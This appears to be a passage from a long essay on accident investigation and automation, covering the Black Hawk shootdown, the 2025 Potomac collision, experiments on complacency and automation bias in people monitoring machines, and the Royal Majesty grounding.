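Leveson's account differs partly in that it counts official rules diverging from one another as drift. The helicopter pilots had the wrong code and frequency for the zone because of their instructions, so following those instructions more closely would have changed nothing. She also puts more weight on the lack of control from above. If practice is bound to adapt, someone at a higher level has to find out how it has adapted and decide whether it is still safe.

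Snook and Leveson also disagree about some of what happened on the radar aircraft. A faulty console had forced the en route controller to move away from the zone controller, and Snook thought this helped explain why the two did not share what they knew. Leveson replies that crews normally kept helicopters with the en route controller even when the two controllers sat side by side. The en route controller also believed the Black Hawks were near the border, so he could not have told his colleague where they were. Snook also pointed out that the crew had never trained as a team. Leveson finds this unconvincing because experienced controllers and instructors were just as confused about who was responsible for helicopters. Her replies about the handover are persuasive, but they do not show that a crew who knew each other better would have missed the arrow on the senior controller's screen.

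### Where individuals erred

The lead pilot failed several times by Leveson's definition. The rules were secret, but as far as outsiders can reconstruct them, they required him to identify the aircraft properly, consider whether it was lost or in distress, and report to the airborne commander. He did none of these adequately. Syria and Turkey also flew Hinds, so even if the helicopters had been Hinds, they might not have been Iraqi. An officer who ran the squadrons' weekly meetings testified that he told them each time that a helicopter on their radar was probably American, Turkish or from the United Nations. His testimony weakens the explanation that the pilots simply believed what they had heard.

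There was no emergency. The helicopters were slow, posed no real threat to the fighters and had moved less than 14 miles since the first radar contact. The mission director told the GAO that the F-15s could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could have left the zone. Snook and the GAO both mention a possible motive for haste, though Leveson calls it speculation. F-16s were due within 10 to 15 minutes, and their pilots, who were rivals of the F-15 pilots, had already shot down an aircraft during the operation.

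The wingman told investigators that he had not identified the helicopters as either friendly or hostile. He saw what he expected to see after the lead pilot's call, did not say he was unsure, and fired. Six months later, at a hearing on whether he should face a court-martial, he testified that he could identify them as Hinds.

The radar crew also failed in their job of tracking friendly aircraft and warning the fighters about them. Two instructors were aboard to help the new crew. When the F-15s attacked, one was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area, where he read and took a nap. It is not clear that their presence would have helped, since one said he saw no need to brief crews about the helicopters' code names.

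A machine may have failed as well. Nobody has explained why the secure IFF query brought only a brief friendly reply, even after investigators took the equipment apart and re-enacted the encounter. Incorrect settings, faulty equipment and the mountains are all possible causes.

### What the STAMP reading adds and hides

Secretary of Defense William Perry summarised the official findings in four points: the pilots misidentified the helicopters, the radar crew did not intervene, the task force had not integrated the helicopters into its operations, and the IFF systems failed. Leveson objects that such a list stops people from learning more. This is a little unfair, since the third point is about organisation, but that point gives little idea of what to repair.

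The helicopter pilots did not change frequency because they were following an instruction, given for safety, that nobody had reconciled with the fighters' orders. An analysis that stopped at the cockpit would conclude that they had neglected to change it. Leveson notes that only Piper, who attended the hearings, reported the instruction. The official report, the GAO and Snook all left it out.

Many of the changes after the accident addressed coordination between aircraft and radar crews. The radar crews had to broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters to all aircraft. Helicopters had to use the zone's codes, monitor its common frequency and confirm radio contact at least every 20 minutes. The Army fitted its helicopters with compatible radios and put white strips on the rotor blades to make the helicopters easier to recognise from above. The Air Force also addressed individual performance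 by retraining and recertifying every member of its radar crews.

STAMP is less helpful for deciding how much each flaw mattered. An Air Force task force concluded that the F-15s should have displayed a reply from the helicopters whatever code they were sending, so the wrong code probably made no difference. The frequency alone probably made no difference either, since the radios could not communicate anyway. One clear warning from the radar crew would very likely have saved 26 lives. Leveson remarks that nearly every type of cause in her classification appears in this accident, and that most accidents involve many of them. Because STAMP finds so many causes and gives no way to rank them, investigators have to choose what to fix first on other grounds.

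The vocabulary can also make responsibility unclear. Leveson lists an incorrect model of the rules of engagement among the pilots' flaws, but a pilot who misunderstood a rule and one who knowingly ignored it may behave the same way. The difference matters for prevention as well as blame, because better briefings might help the first pilot, while the second needs supervision. There were signs that supervision was the problem. A week earlier, an airborne commander had called F-15s off an Iraqi aircraft that he judged to be outside the zone, and the pilots had received a fresh order to report to him. Most of the pilots whom the task force commander had sent home for breaking rules flew F-15s. Leveson includes these facts and traces them to weak control of discipline, but her diagram of the pilots' level does not distinguish ignorance from disobedience.

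Prosecution made it harder to learn what had happened, because the pilots' accounts changed between the first interviews and the later hearings, and no one can now tell which versions were true.

### The collision near Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk collided with an airliner about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. According to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, the helicopter's route passed under the landing path to one of the runways. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum height of 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would have been about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach, and closer if the helicopter flew further west.

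Between January 2018 and February 2025, aeroplanes and helicopters on two routes by the airport were recorded within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to review the routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that it had.

The altimeters illustrate an unsafe interaction. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, which was within the permitted tolerances, so its crew probably believed they were below 200 feet when they hit the airliner at about 278. This permitted error was larger than the space between the two paths. Investigators examined 523 helicopter flights on that stretch of the route and found that 260 had exceeded the height limit at some point.

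But apart from the missing FAA reviews, people also failed to do what their jobs required. The helicopter's instructor twice reported the airliner in sight, although investigators concluded that he had not identified it. The controller had a heavy workload, handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, and gave incomplete warnings. He told the helicopter's pilots to pass behind the airliner, but one of them pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words.

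The instructor had said he could see the airliner, so the controller made him responsible for keeping clear of it. Otherwise, the rules for that airspace would have required the two aircraft to stay 500 feet apart vertically or a mile and a half apart horizontally, and either would have been more than enough to allow for a 100-foot altimeter error.

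## Experiments on people who monitor automation

Near Washington, the controller left a pilot to keep two aircraft apart. When engineers give a job like that to a machine, they usually keep a person to watch it and take over if it goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people are bad at this kind of monitoring, and that automation also takes away the practice they need for taking over. Experimenters have since measured how much people miss when a machine shares the work. They still disagree about whether someone who seldom checks a reliable machine is making a mistake.

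### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, and the operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Usually they still have to monitor whether the automatic system is working and take control when it is not.

Taking control requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles quickly, whereas inexperienced operators over-correct and make the output swing around the target. Operators who have only watched for a long time may therefore over-correct when they take over, at a time when something else is wrong with the plant. They will then find it hard to tell the fault from the effects of their own corrections.

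Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant, which Leveson would call a process model. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes early for their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for that. She also mentioned a worry that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations of operators would not have.

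Bainbridge's account of monitoring relied on the vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. In the best known, people watched a pointer step round a blank dial and reported the rare occasions when it moved two steps at once. They missed more of these double steps as the watch went on. Bainbridge concluded that nobody, however motivated, can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A gradual decline does not strictly support such a firm limit, but Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, also argue that perfect vigilance is impossible.

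An alarm can monitor the system in place of an operator, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

A computer may decide faster, and take more into account, than a person can follow. Even a fully attentive operator then cannot check each decision in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Yet engineers may have brought in the computer because they thought human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task".

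Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, an automatic valve can keep the temperature normal by opening further, until it is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

She did not claim that people always relax. In one experiment she cited, computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and had the added work of checking the computer. She also knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched to manual control unless managers were present. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, failing that, training them on simulators. Operators might then need the most training for systems that rarely require them to intervene.

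Bainbridge's paper reported no experiment of her own, but Strauch describes some relevant earlier evidence in *Ironies of Automation*, a tribute that reuses her title. Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel had found that people detected a system's failures better when they controlled it by hand than when they monitored an automatic controller. But someone controlling a system by hand also sees how it responds to each movement, so inattention may not explain the difference.

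### When the machine's reliability stays constant

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran a more direct test, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did two tasks by hand, tracking and fuel management, while an automatic system handled a third, detecting malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those.

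The experimenters varied the machine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant groups were detecting substantially fewer of the malfunctions the machine missed than those in the alternating groups.

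*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that participants detected more than 70 per cent of malfunctions when they did the monitoring task by hand. Their detection rate fell substantially when the machine did that task and they attended to the other two tasks.

In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task. People then detected the machine's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. Complacency therefore differs from the decline that Mackworth measured, which occurred even though his subjects had nothing else to do. Parasuraman's subjects did badly only when they had other tasks. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies on both topics, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated competition for attention as a condition for complacency.

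*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes eye-movement research in which operators who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Other researchers moved that display to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing it, but the problem persisted, so people can evidently look at a display without attending to it.

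Varying the machine's performance kept people alert, but nobody would deliberately make a good machine worse every ten minutes. Bainbridge had already considered adding artificial failures to keep operators awake, and rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the computer.

### Missed events and false instructions

Parasuraman's participants had to catch what the machine missed. A machine can also give wrong advice, and Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both problems in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

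Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events in all. If a student did nothing about a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

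Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could make both kinds of error, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

The table gives the average number of correct responses. Skitka does not report a separate figure for the students without the aid on the last six events, but it can be calculated by subtraction from their total.

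| Type of event | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| The aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| The aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When an automated aid gave no alert, its users missed 41 per cent of events that students without an aid almost never missed. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about two times in three, even though a reliable gauge or map in front of them contradicted it. Nearly a quarter of the users followed all six wrong instructions.

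The figures for silent events slightly overstate how well both groups did, because Skitka counted any response, even pressing the wrong button, as noticing the event. She scored both groups this way, so the scoring does not explain the gap between them.

The aid still improved the total score. Students who used it gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about 6 fewer on the other 12. But if an error on one of those 12 events did twice the harm of any other error, the students would have done better without the aid. In a real cockpit or control room, the events that a machine misses may well be the unusual ones, which designers rely on the person to handle.

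The total also shows that the students added little to the machine's score. They averaged 88.7 with the aid, and anyone who had always obeyed it would have scored 88. The students caught nearly half of the aid's errors, but they lost almost as much by making mistakes on events it had handled correctly.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two accounts of automation bias, excessive trust and mental shortcuts. Skitka's students, however, underestimated the aid. It announced 94 per cent of events, and they guessed 81 per cent. They gave these estimates after the experiment, so they may have trusted the aid more at the time. Still, students who expected a machine to miss nearly one event in five had good reason to watch the gauges. Errors of both kinds were more common among students who said that the aid had let them offload responsibility.

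### Why the two error rates do not multiply

Suppose a machine misses 1 case in 100 and an inspector working alone misses 1 in 10. Multiplying these rates gives a combined miss rate of 1 in 1,000, which is correct only if the two miss cases independently. It is wrong if the inspector relaxes when the machine is running. The second rate should be the inspector's chance of missing a case that the machine has already missed.

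If the person misses half of the cases the machine misses, the pair misses 1 case in 200, five times the 1 in 1,000 that the multiplication suggests. If the person stops looking altogether, the pair misses 1 in 100, the same as the machine alone. To reach 1 in 1,000 with a person who misses half, the engineers would need a machine that missed only 1 case in 500.

Skitka's figures allow the same comparison with real people. The aid was silent on 6 events in 100. Students without an aid missed 3 per cent of those 6, or 0.18 events in 100. Students with the aid missed 2.44, more than thirteen times as many.

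A person and a machine can also tend to miss the same things without any change in the person's behaviour. A faint crack in a casting may be hard for both a camera and an inspector to see, so the inspector is more likely to miss the cracks that the camera misses than the ones it catches. But this cannot explain Skitka's result, because the students without an aid found the same six events easy.

Improving the machine may therefore help less than its designers expect. If they halve its misses, but people respond by overlooking twice as large a share of those that remain, the person and machine together miss as many cases as before. Merritt and colleagues cite research in which people detected more of a machine's failures when it was less reliable. This suggests that reduced human detection can offset some of the improvement, but it does not establish that it ever offsets all of it.

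Adding another person has the same weakness. In a further experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, all with the automated aid, and found no significant difference between the two groups in how many unannounced events they missed. In each pair, a pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons, while a co-pilot helped to watch for events and did multiplication problems to simulate other duties. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss the same event less than 10 per cent of the time.

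She suggests that social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in a group, may reduce any benefit of adding a second monitor. The multiplication problems could also have kept the co-pilots from watching. Either way, the pairs did not amount to two full-time monitors.

### Training, expertise and accountability

The same experiment tested three kinds of instruction. Skitka told some participants that they could check the aid's directions against the gauges and the map, and others that they must check them. She warned a third group that people tend to rely too much on such aids, explained the two kinds of error this leads to, and told them to check. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every direction.

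People who received the explanation followed fewer of the six wrong instructions, 2.59 on average, compared with 3.31 for those who had to check and 3.84 for those who could check but didn't have to. The word "Verify" made no significant difference. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a wrong instruction gives people something to check at a definite moment. When the aid is silent, nothing prompts them, so they have to watch the gauges constantly, which is the work the aid seemed to have taken over. Even the best-trained group still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

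Experienced professionals have the problem too. Merritt and colleagues cite studies that found complacency in experts as well as novices. Skitka reports that automation bias persisted among professional pilots who flew a simulator in crews of two, but the study did not compare them with pilots flying alone.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors of both kinds when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experimenters had made them so, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show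 that an employer could produce the same effect by holding pilots accountable.

### Whether rare checking is a mistake

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Checking takes time from other work, so it can be right to check a reliable machine rarely, and anyone who does so will sometimes miss a fault. An experimenter has to work out how often an ideal monitor would have checked before calling a person complacent.

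A simple model illustrates the point. Suppose that a fault lasts until somebody checks. Each check costs *c* in lost attention, faults arise at a rate of *r* per minute, and each minute that a fault goes unnoticed costs *d*. If a person checks every *T* minutes, a fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average. The cost per minute is then:

*c*/*T* + *rdT*/2

The cost is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*rd*). If a check costs 1, an unnoticed fault costs 20 a minute and a fault occurs once every 1,000 minutes, the person should check every 10 minutes. If the machine becomes a hundred times more reliable, the person should check every 100 minutes, and a fault will go unnoticed for 50 minutes on average instead of 5. If faults are visible for only ten seconds, as on Skitka's gauges, someone who checks every 100 minutes will miss nearly all of them.

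However, the standard depends on the model. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. In that model, the best checking strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. The paper applies the model to existing data and finds that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a more "expensive" way than others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were growing complacent.

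Skitka's results partly support both sides. A student who always obeyed the aid without checking would have outperformed the average student who had no aid, so relying on it was sensible if all errors counted equally. But if the students with the aid had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved. Skitka found no significant improvement, and these students reported as much effort as those without the aid.

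The assumption of independence fails equally whether a person checks less out of laziness or because checking less is optimal, so the dispute does not affect the safety calculation. It does affect the remedy. Telling an optimal monitor to try harder would make the rest of their work worse, so the designers would have to change the workload, the display or the machine.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made the more basic objection that complacency relabels the outcome without explaining it. An investigator asks why an operator missed a fault and answers that the operator was complacent, but the only evidence of complacency is the missed fault, so no observation could prove the explanation wrong. Outside the laboratory, people have called the officers of a grounded cruise ship and the operator of a self-driving test car complacent, and investigators who accept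 complacency as a cause may look no further.

In a 2017 review, Gouraud and colleagues cite a study of aviation incident reports in which 77 per cent of the cases of suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable failure of vigilance. But the suspicion of over-reliance may have arisen because somebody had not been watching, which would make the finding circular.

Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending three related concepts: trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (knowing what is going on in one's surroundings). They argued that researchers can measure these through behaviour, bodily signs and people's own reports, and can distinguish them from performance. Complacency was not one of the three, but a similar argument can be made for it. An eye tracker can record how often someone looks at a gauge before any fault appears, so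 the measurement need not depend on the outcome.

That answers the charge of circularity but does not meet Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard, because counting people's glances does not establish how many they should have made. According to Merritt and colleagues, definitions of complacency generally require both that people monitor less than they should and that they perform worse as a result. Under such a definition, someone who neglects a machine that happens to work all day is not complacent, which seems wrong for a concept meant to help prevent accidents.

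The findings from experiments comparing people with and without automation do not depend on how this dispute ends. Whatever the reason is called, Skitka's students who had the aid missed more of the same events than those who did not.

### Wandering minds

Complacency could mean that people think about something else. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian tested whether people's minds also wander more when the machine is more reliable.

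Sixteen volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles for 50 minutes on each of two days. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40 per cent of cases on one day and 7 per cent on the other. About every two minutes, the volunteers were asked on a second screen what they had been thinking about.

The volunteers trusted the more reliable autopilot more, rating it 3.82 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.93 for the other. But their minds did not wander from the task significantly more often with it. Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30 per cent of the answers in the first ten minutes to 47 per cent in the last ten, and the autopilot's reliability did not significantly change this increase.

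The experiment had only 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Gouraud and colleagues also point out that complacency may take longer to develop than the time novices spend in a laboratory, whereas professional operators supervise their systems for thousands of hours.

The volunteers caught 92 per cent of the reliable autopilot's five errors and 87 per cent of the unreliable one's 27. (The paper attaches these figures to the wrong conditions, since only the unreliable autopilot made 27 errors.) The volunteers were therefore no worse at catching errors when errors were rare, though the researchers had not designed the experiment to compare performance. An orange circle appeared around an obstacle when the drone came too close, which made errors hard to miss. The volunteers also had no competing manual task, so the result fits Parasuraman's finding that reliability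 made no difference when monitoring was the only job.

### Railway signallers at work

Most of these experiments used students or other novices, who had little at stake and only a few hours to learn how the machine behaved. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (*Understanding Is Key*, 2018) instead watched experienced British railway signallers for 90 minutes at a time. An automatic system set train routes according to the timetable, and the signallers monitored it and stepped in when they thought it necessary.

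Signallers behaved quite differently even when conditions on their workstations were very similar. Some intervened more, and some spent more time on things unconnected with signalling, such as reading a newspaper or making tea. These differences were associated with differences in some aspects of trust. The strongest factor in the signallers' trust was understanding what the system was doing, whereas laboratory studies had usually found that trust depends mostly on how reliable and competent a machine is.

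The signallers also had choices that many laboratory participants lack. They could set a route before the system did, or switch the system off for one section of track and leave it running elsewhere. Bainbridge wanted operators to keep practising in some way like this, and these signallers did so during their normal work.

The study did not measure how many of the system's errors the signallers would have missed. Signallers who read a newspaper while the trains run on time may know from long experience when they will need to step in, or they may have stopped watching. An observer cannot tell which from 90 minutes of normal traffic.

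## The grounding of the Royal Majesty, 1995

The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* also supervised a system that rarely needed intervention. On 9 June 1995 the ship left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The next evening it ran aground near Nantucket Island in clear weather, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. The grounding injured nobody but cost about $7 million, including $5 million in revenue lost during repairs. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began when a cable came loose less than an hour after departure.

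### The receiver changes mode

The cable connected a GPS satellite receiver to its antenna on the roof of the bridge. The signal stopped at 12:52, came back briefly at 13:09 and was permanently lost by 13:12. Investigators never established why the connection came apart. The cable lay unprotected where people sometimes walked, and somebody had painted over it at least twice. The human factors researchers Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) suggest in *On Your Watch* that a crew member lowering the flags may have tripped over it.

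Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, as its designers intended. It used the ship's heading and speed to estimate how far the ship had moved from its last known position. The estimate did not account for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship west-southwest at about half a mile an hour. Over the voyage, this put the ship's direction of travel off by less than two degrees, too little for anyone on the bridge to feel.

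The receiver signalled the change in four ways:

- it chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch;
- it showed the letters SOL and DR on its screen for as long as the signal was missing;
- it marked the positions it sent to other devices as invalid;
- it closed a switch that could operate an external alarm.

The installer had not connected an alarm to the switch. The receiver stood in the chart room, behind the main console, so an officer at the console could easily miss the chirp. Lützhöft and Dekker say the letters were about one-sixth the size of the position figures, which looked the same as before.

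For the next 33 hours the officers read those figures every hour and marked the position on a paper chart. All three testified that they had not seen the letters, though they knew what the letters meant. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that the officers looked for a position and saw one. They think a good display has to help people notice what they do not expect. The NTSB adds that the letters had often appeared during brief losses of signal on earlier voyages, so the officers may have learned to ignore them.

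The NTSB cites the 1992 crash of an Airbus near Strasbourg as an example of people mistaking the mode a machine is in. The pilots had entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, and the two displays looked almost identical. Those pilots had just given the machine an instruction, which is a natural moment to check its mode, whereas the ship's receiver changed mode without any command.

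### Why the autopilot sounded no alarm

The autopilot steered along a programmed track and normally corrected for wind and current by comparing the receiver's position with that track. Once the receiver was sending position estimates that left out the drift, the autopilot could no longer detect the drift or correct for it.

Asaf Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* gives a simplified version of the messages between the two devices. Each message named GPS as its source, gave the time and position, and ended with "valid" or "invalid". Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other devices would read the last word. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to do so. Its engineers expected a receiver that lost its satellite signal to send blank positions, stop sending, or repeat the same position. The industry's data standard had no agreed way for a receiver to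 report that it had switched to dead reckoning.

The autopilot also made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But it restarted this estimate from each position it accepted from the receiver, and it used the same compass and speed log. If both calculations started from position *x* and used the same velocity *v*, both gave *x* + *vt* after a time *t*. With a drift velocity of *w*, the ship was really at *x* + *vt* + *wt*, but the two estimates agreed however large *w* was.

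Tests after the accident showed that if the receiver had also lacked heading and speed data, it would have kept sending its last position unchanged. The autopilot could detect that. At 19 knots, its average speed on the first day, the ship would have moved 200 metres from the frozen position in about 20 seconds. The backup kept the position moving and so removed the sign that would probably have alerted the crew.

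### Checks that shared a source

The officers had several other ways to notice the error, but some of them used the same receiver.

| Check | Where the information came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's position alarm | The receiver, and an estimate from the same compass and speed log | Silent |
| Hourly marks on the paper chart | The receiver | Ship on track |
| Map of the route drawn over the radar picture | The receiver, for the ship's place on the map | Ship on track |
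| Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land | Independent | No effective comparison |
| Depth alarm | Independent | Still at its harbour setting |
| Buoys | Independent, but the officers used the map to identify them | One mistaken, one missing |
| Lookouts | Independent | Reports not acted on |

The master, who had spent 32 years at sea, required the officers to mark the ship's position on the chart every hour. When he visited the bridge, he compared the marks with the radar map. Both relied on the same receiver, so their agreement showed only that the officers had copied its figures correctly.

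One device fed by the receiver, a recorder on the rear wall of the bridge, did give strange results. For the rest of the voyage it logged courses of 197 and 0 degrees while the ship was steering about 336, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

### Checks that could have worked

Loran-C gave the right position when the master had it checked after the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about a mile. According to Degani, the ship was then about 14 miles off its route. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been making deliberate comparisons.

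Lützhöft and Dekker point out that comparing two sets of coordinates without plotting them takes mental effort. That might excuse an officer who overlooked a one-mile difference, but an error of 14 miles would have changed the longitude by about a quarter of a degree, which is hard to miss for anyone comparing the figures at all.

The depth alarm should have sounded when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. Someone had left it at zero, the setting that stops it from sounding constantly in port. Set to three metres, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. He could also have pressed a button to show the depth on the main console.

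The chief officer misidentified the first buoy partly because of a coincidence. He was expecting a buoy called BA, which marked the entrance to the Boston shipping lane. Another buoy, AR, lay 15 miles to the west-southwest of it, and the ship was off course by about the same distance in about the same direction. The radar echo from AR therefore appeared where the map showed BA. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming by eye which buoy it was. When the master asked whether he had detected BA on radar, he said yes. He did not mention that he could not identify it by sight, and the master did not ask.

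The second officer took over at 20:00. About half an hour later the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and were not normally visible from the shipping lane. He acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. He had also reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, and the NTSB says the longer range would have shown him the island. But by Degani's account, Nantucket was still about 25 miles away when the lights appeared, so even the 12-mile range would have shown it only later in the watch.

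The second officer never saw the next buoy, BB, but when the master asked about it, he twice said he had. He later said that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallows, and again the second officer did nothing. The ship then swerved unexpectedly. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the other radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

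Two fishing boats had tried to call the ship more than an hour and a half earlier. They called a "cruise boat" in English and gave its position, but they said it was in the wrong place only in Portuguese. The NTSB could not establish whether the second officer was listening, and thought it reasonable that he did not respond. The position they gave was about 17 miles from where he believed he was, so he would have had to know about the error already to recognise that the call was meant for him.

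### Lapses and reasonable habits

Some of this was neglect. Leaving the depth alarm at zero went against the ship's own practice. The master's standing orders required officers to call him if an expected navigation mark did not appear, but when he telephoned at 21:45 and asked whether the second officer had seen the buoy, the second officer falsely said he had. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that the second officer may have taken reporting the buoy to mean reporting that the ship had reached the buoy's position. That may explain why he was not worried, but he had been asked about a sighting. A truthful answer would have left 40 minutes to investigate.

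The officers' reliance on GPS is easier to defend. GPS was accurate to within 100 metres, and near Bermuda the navigator expected the Loran-C position to differ from the GPS position by up to a mile. The company's written instructions also did not require officers to compare the two.

The officers also had a reason to rely on the autopilot's alarm. In earlier years the ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked the satellite signals for a few minutes. The position then jumped about, the radar map jumped with it, and the alarm usually sounded. In February 1995 the company moved the antenna, which largely cured the problem. Lützhöft and Dekker think the cable's exposed route probably dates from that move. By June the officers had learned to recognise bad GPS data by a jumping map, but the map stayed steady when the cable broke.

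None of them had previously served on a ship with an integrated bridge. The second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks before the accident and had three weeks of on-the-job training. STN Atlas sold classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line had not bought any and no regulation required it to. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested automating the overseeing as well.

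The laboratory dispute over complacency showed that it can be sensible to check a reliable machine rarely, but even rare checks would have been enough here. A single proper comparison with Loran-C at noon on the second day would have shown an error of about 12 miles, with ten hours left to correct it. The habit also became harder to justify as the ship approached Nantucket Shoals, which the official sailing directions describe as one of the most dangerous parts of the American coast.

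### A small failure and an unsafe interaction

The antenna connection failed by any definition, so this accident did involve a component failure. The receiver did not fail, since it passed every test afterwards. The autopilot is harder to judge. The NTSB held that STN Atlas should have programmed it to read the "invalid" marks, because the company claimed compatibility with the standard that contained them. But STN Atlas interpreted that standard as requiring a GPS receiver to send blanks when it had no satellite data. The autopilot probably did not fail if we judge it, like the Mars lander's software, by the requirements its builders worked from.

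The loose cable caused the wrong GPS positions, but it doesn't explain why a ship with so many checks sailed on for 33 hours. Losing a satellite signal was an ordinary event, and the receiver had a mode for it. The loss became dangerous because Raytheon relied on the autopilot to read the mark, STN Atlas relied on the receiver to send blanks, the officers relied on the alarm, and the master relied on the officers' reports. While the ship was being built, STN Atlas had been told that Loran-C would take over if GPS data were lost, but not that the receiver would switch to dead reckoning.

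The NTSB called the lost connection a "single-point" failure, meaning one fault that is enough to defeat a system. Lützhöft and Dekker object that no single failure could have caused the grounding. Both are right. The NTSB was describing the electronics, where one loose cable corrupted the position, the map and the alarm together, but the grounding also required the crew to miss the error.

In *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident*, Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues (2003) mapped the causes by asking, for each pair of events, whether the second would have happened without the first. They divided the missed chances to correct the error among the crew, the bridge electronics and the depth alarm. This test identifies what was necessary for the accident, but it does not show whether the cable mattered more than the alarm setting.

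An independent position source could have exposed this error, whereas spare parts would not have helped the lander or the chemical reactor. The ship already had such a source in Loran-C, which sent its positions to the autopilot throughout the voyage. But the autopilot used only one source at a time and never compared the two.

### The official cause and its critics

The NTSB concluded that the ship probably grounded because the officers relied too much on the automation, the company had not trained them adequately, the bridge system and its procedures were badly designed, and the second officer did not act on signs that the ship was off course. It listed weak international standards for training and equipment as contributing factors.

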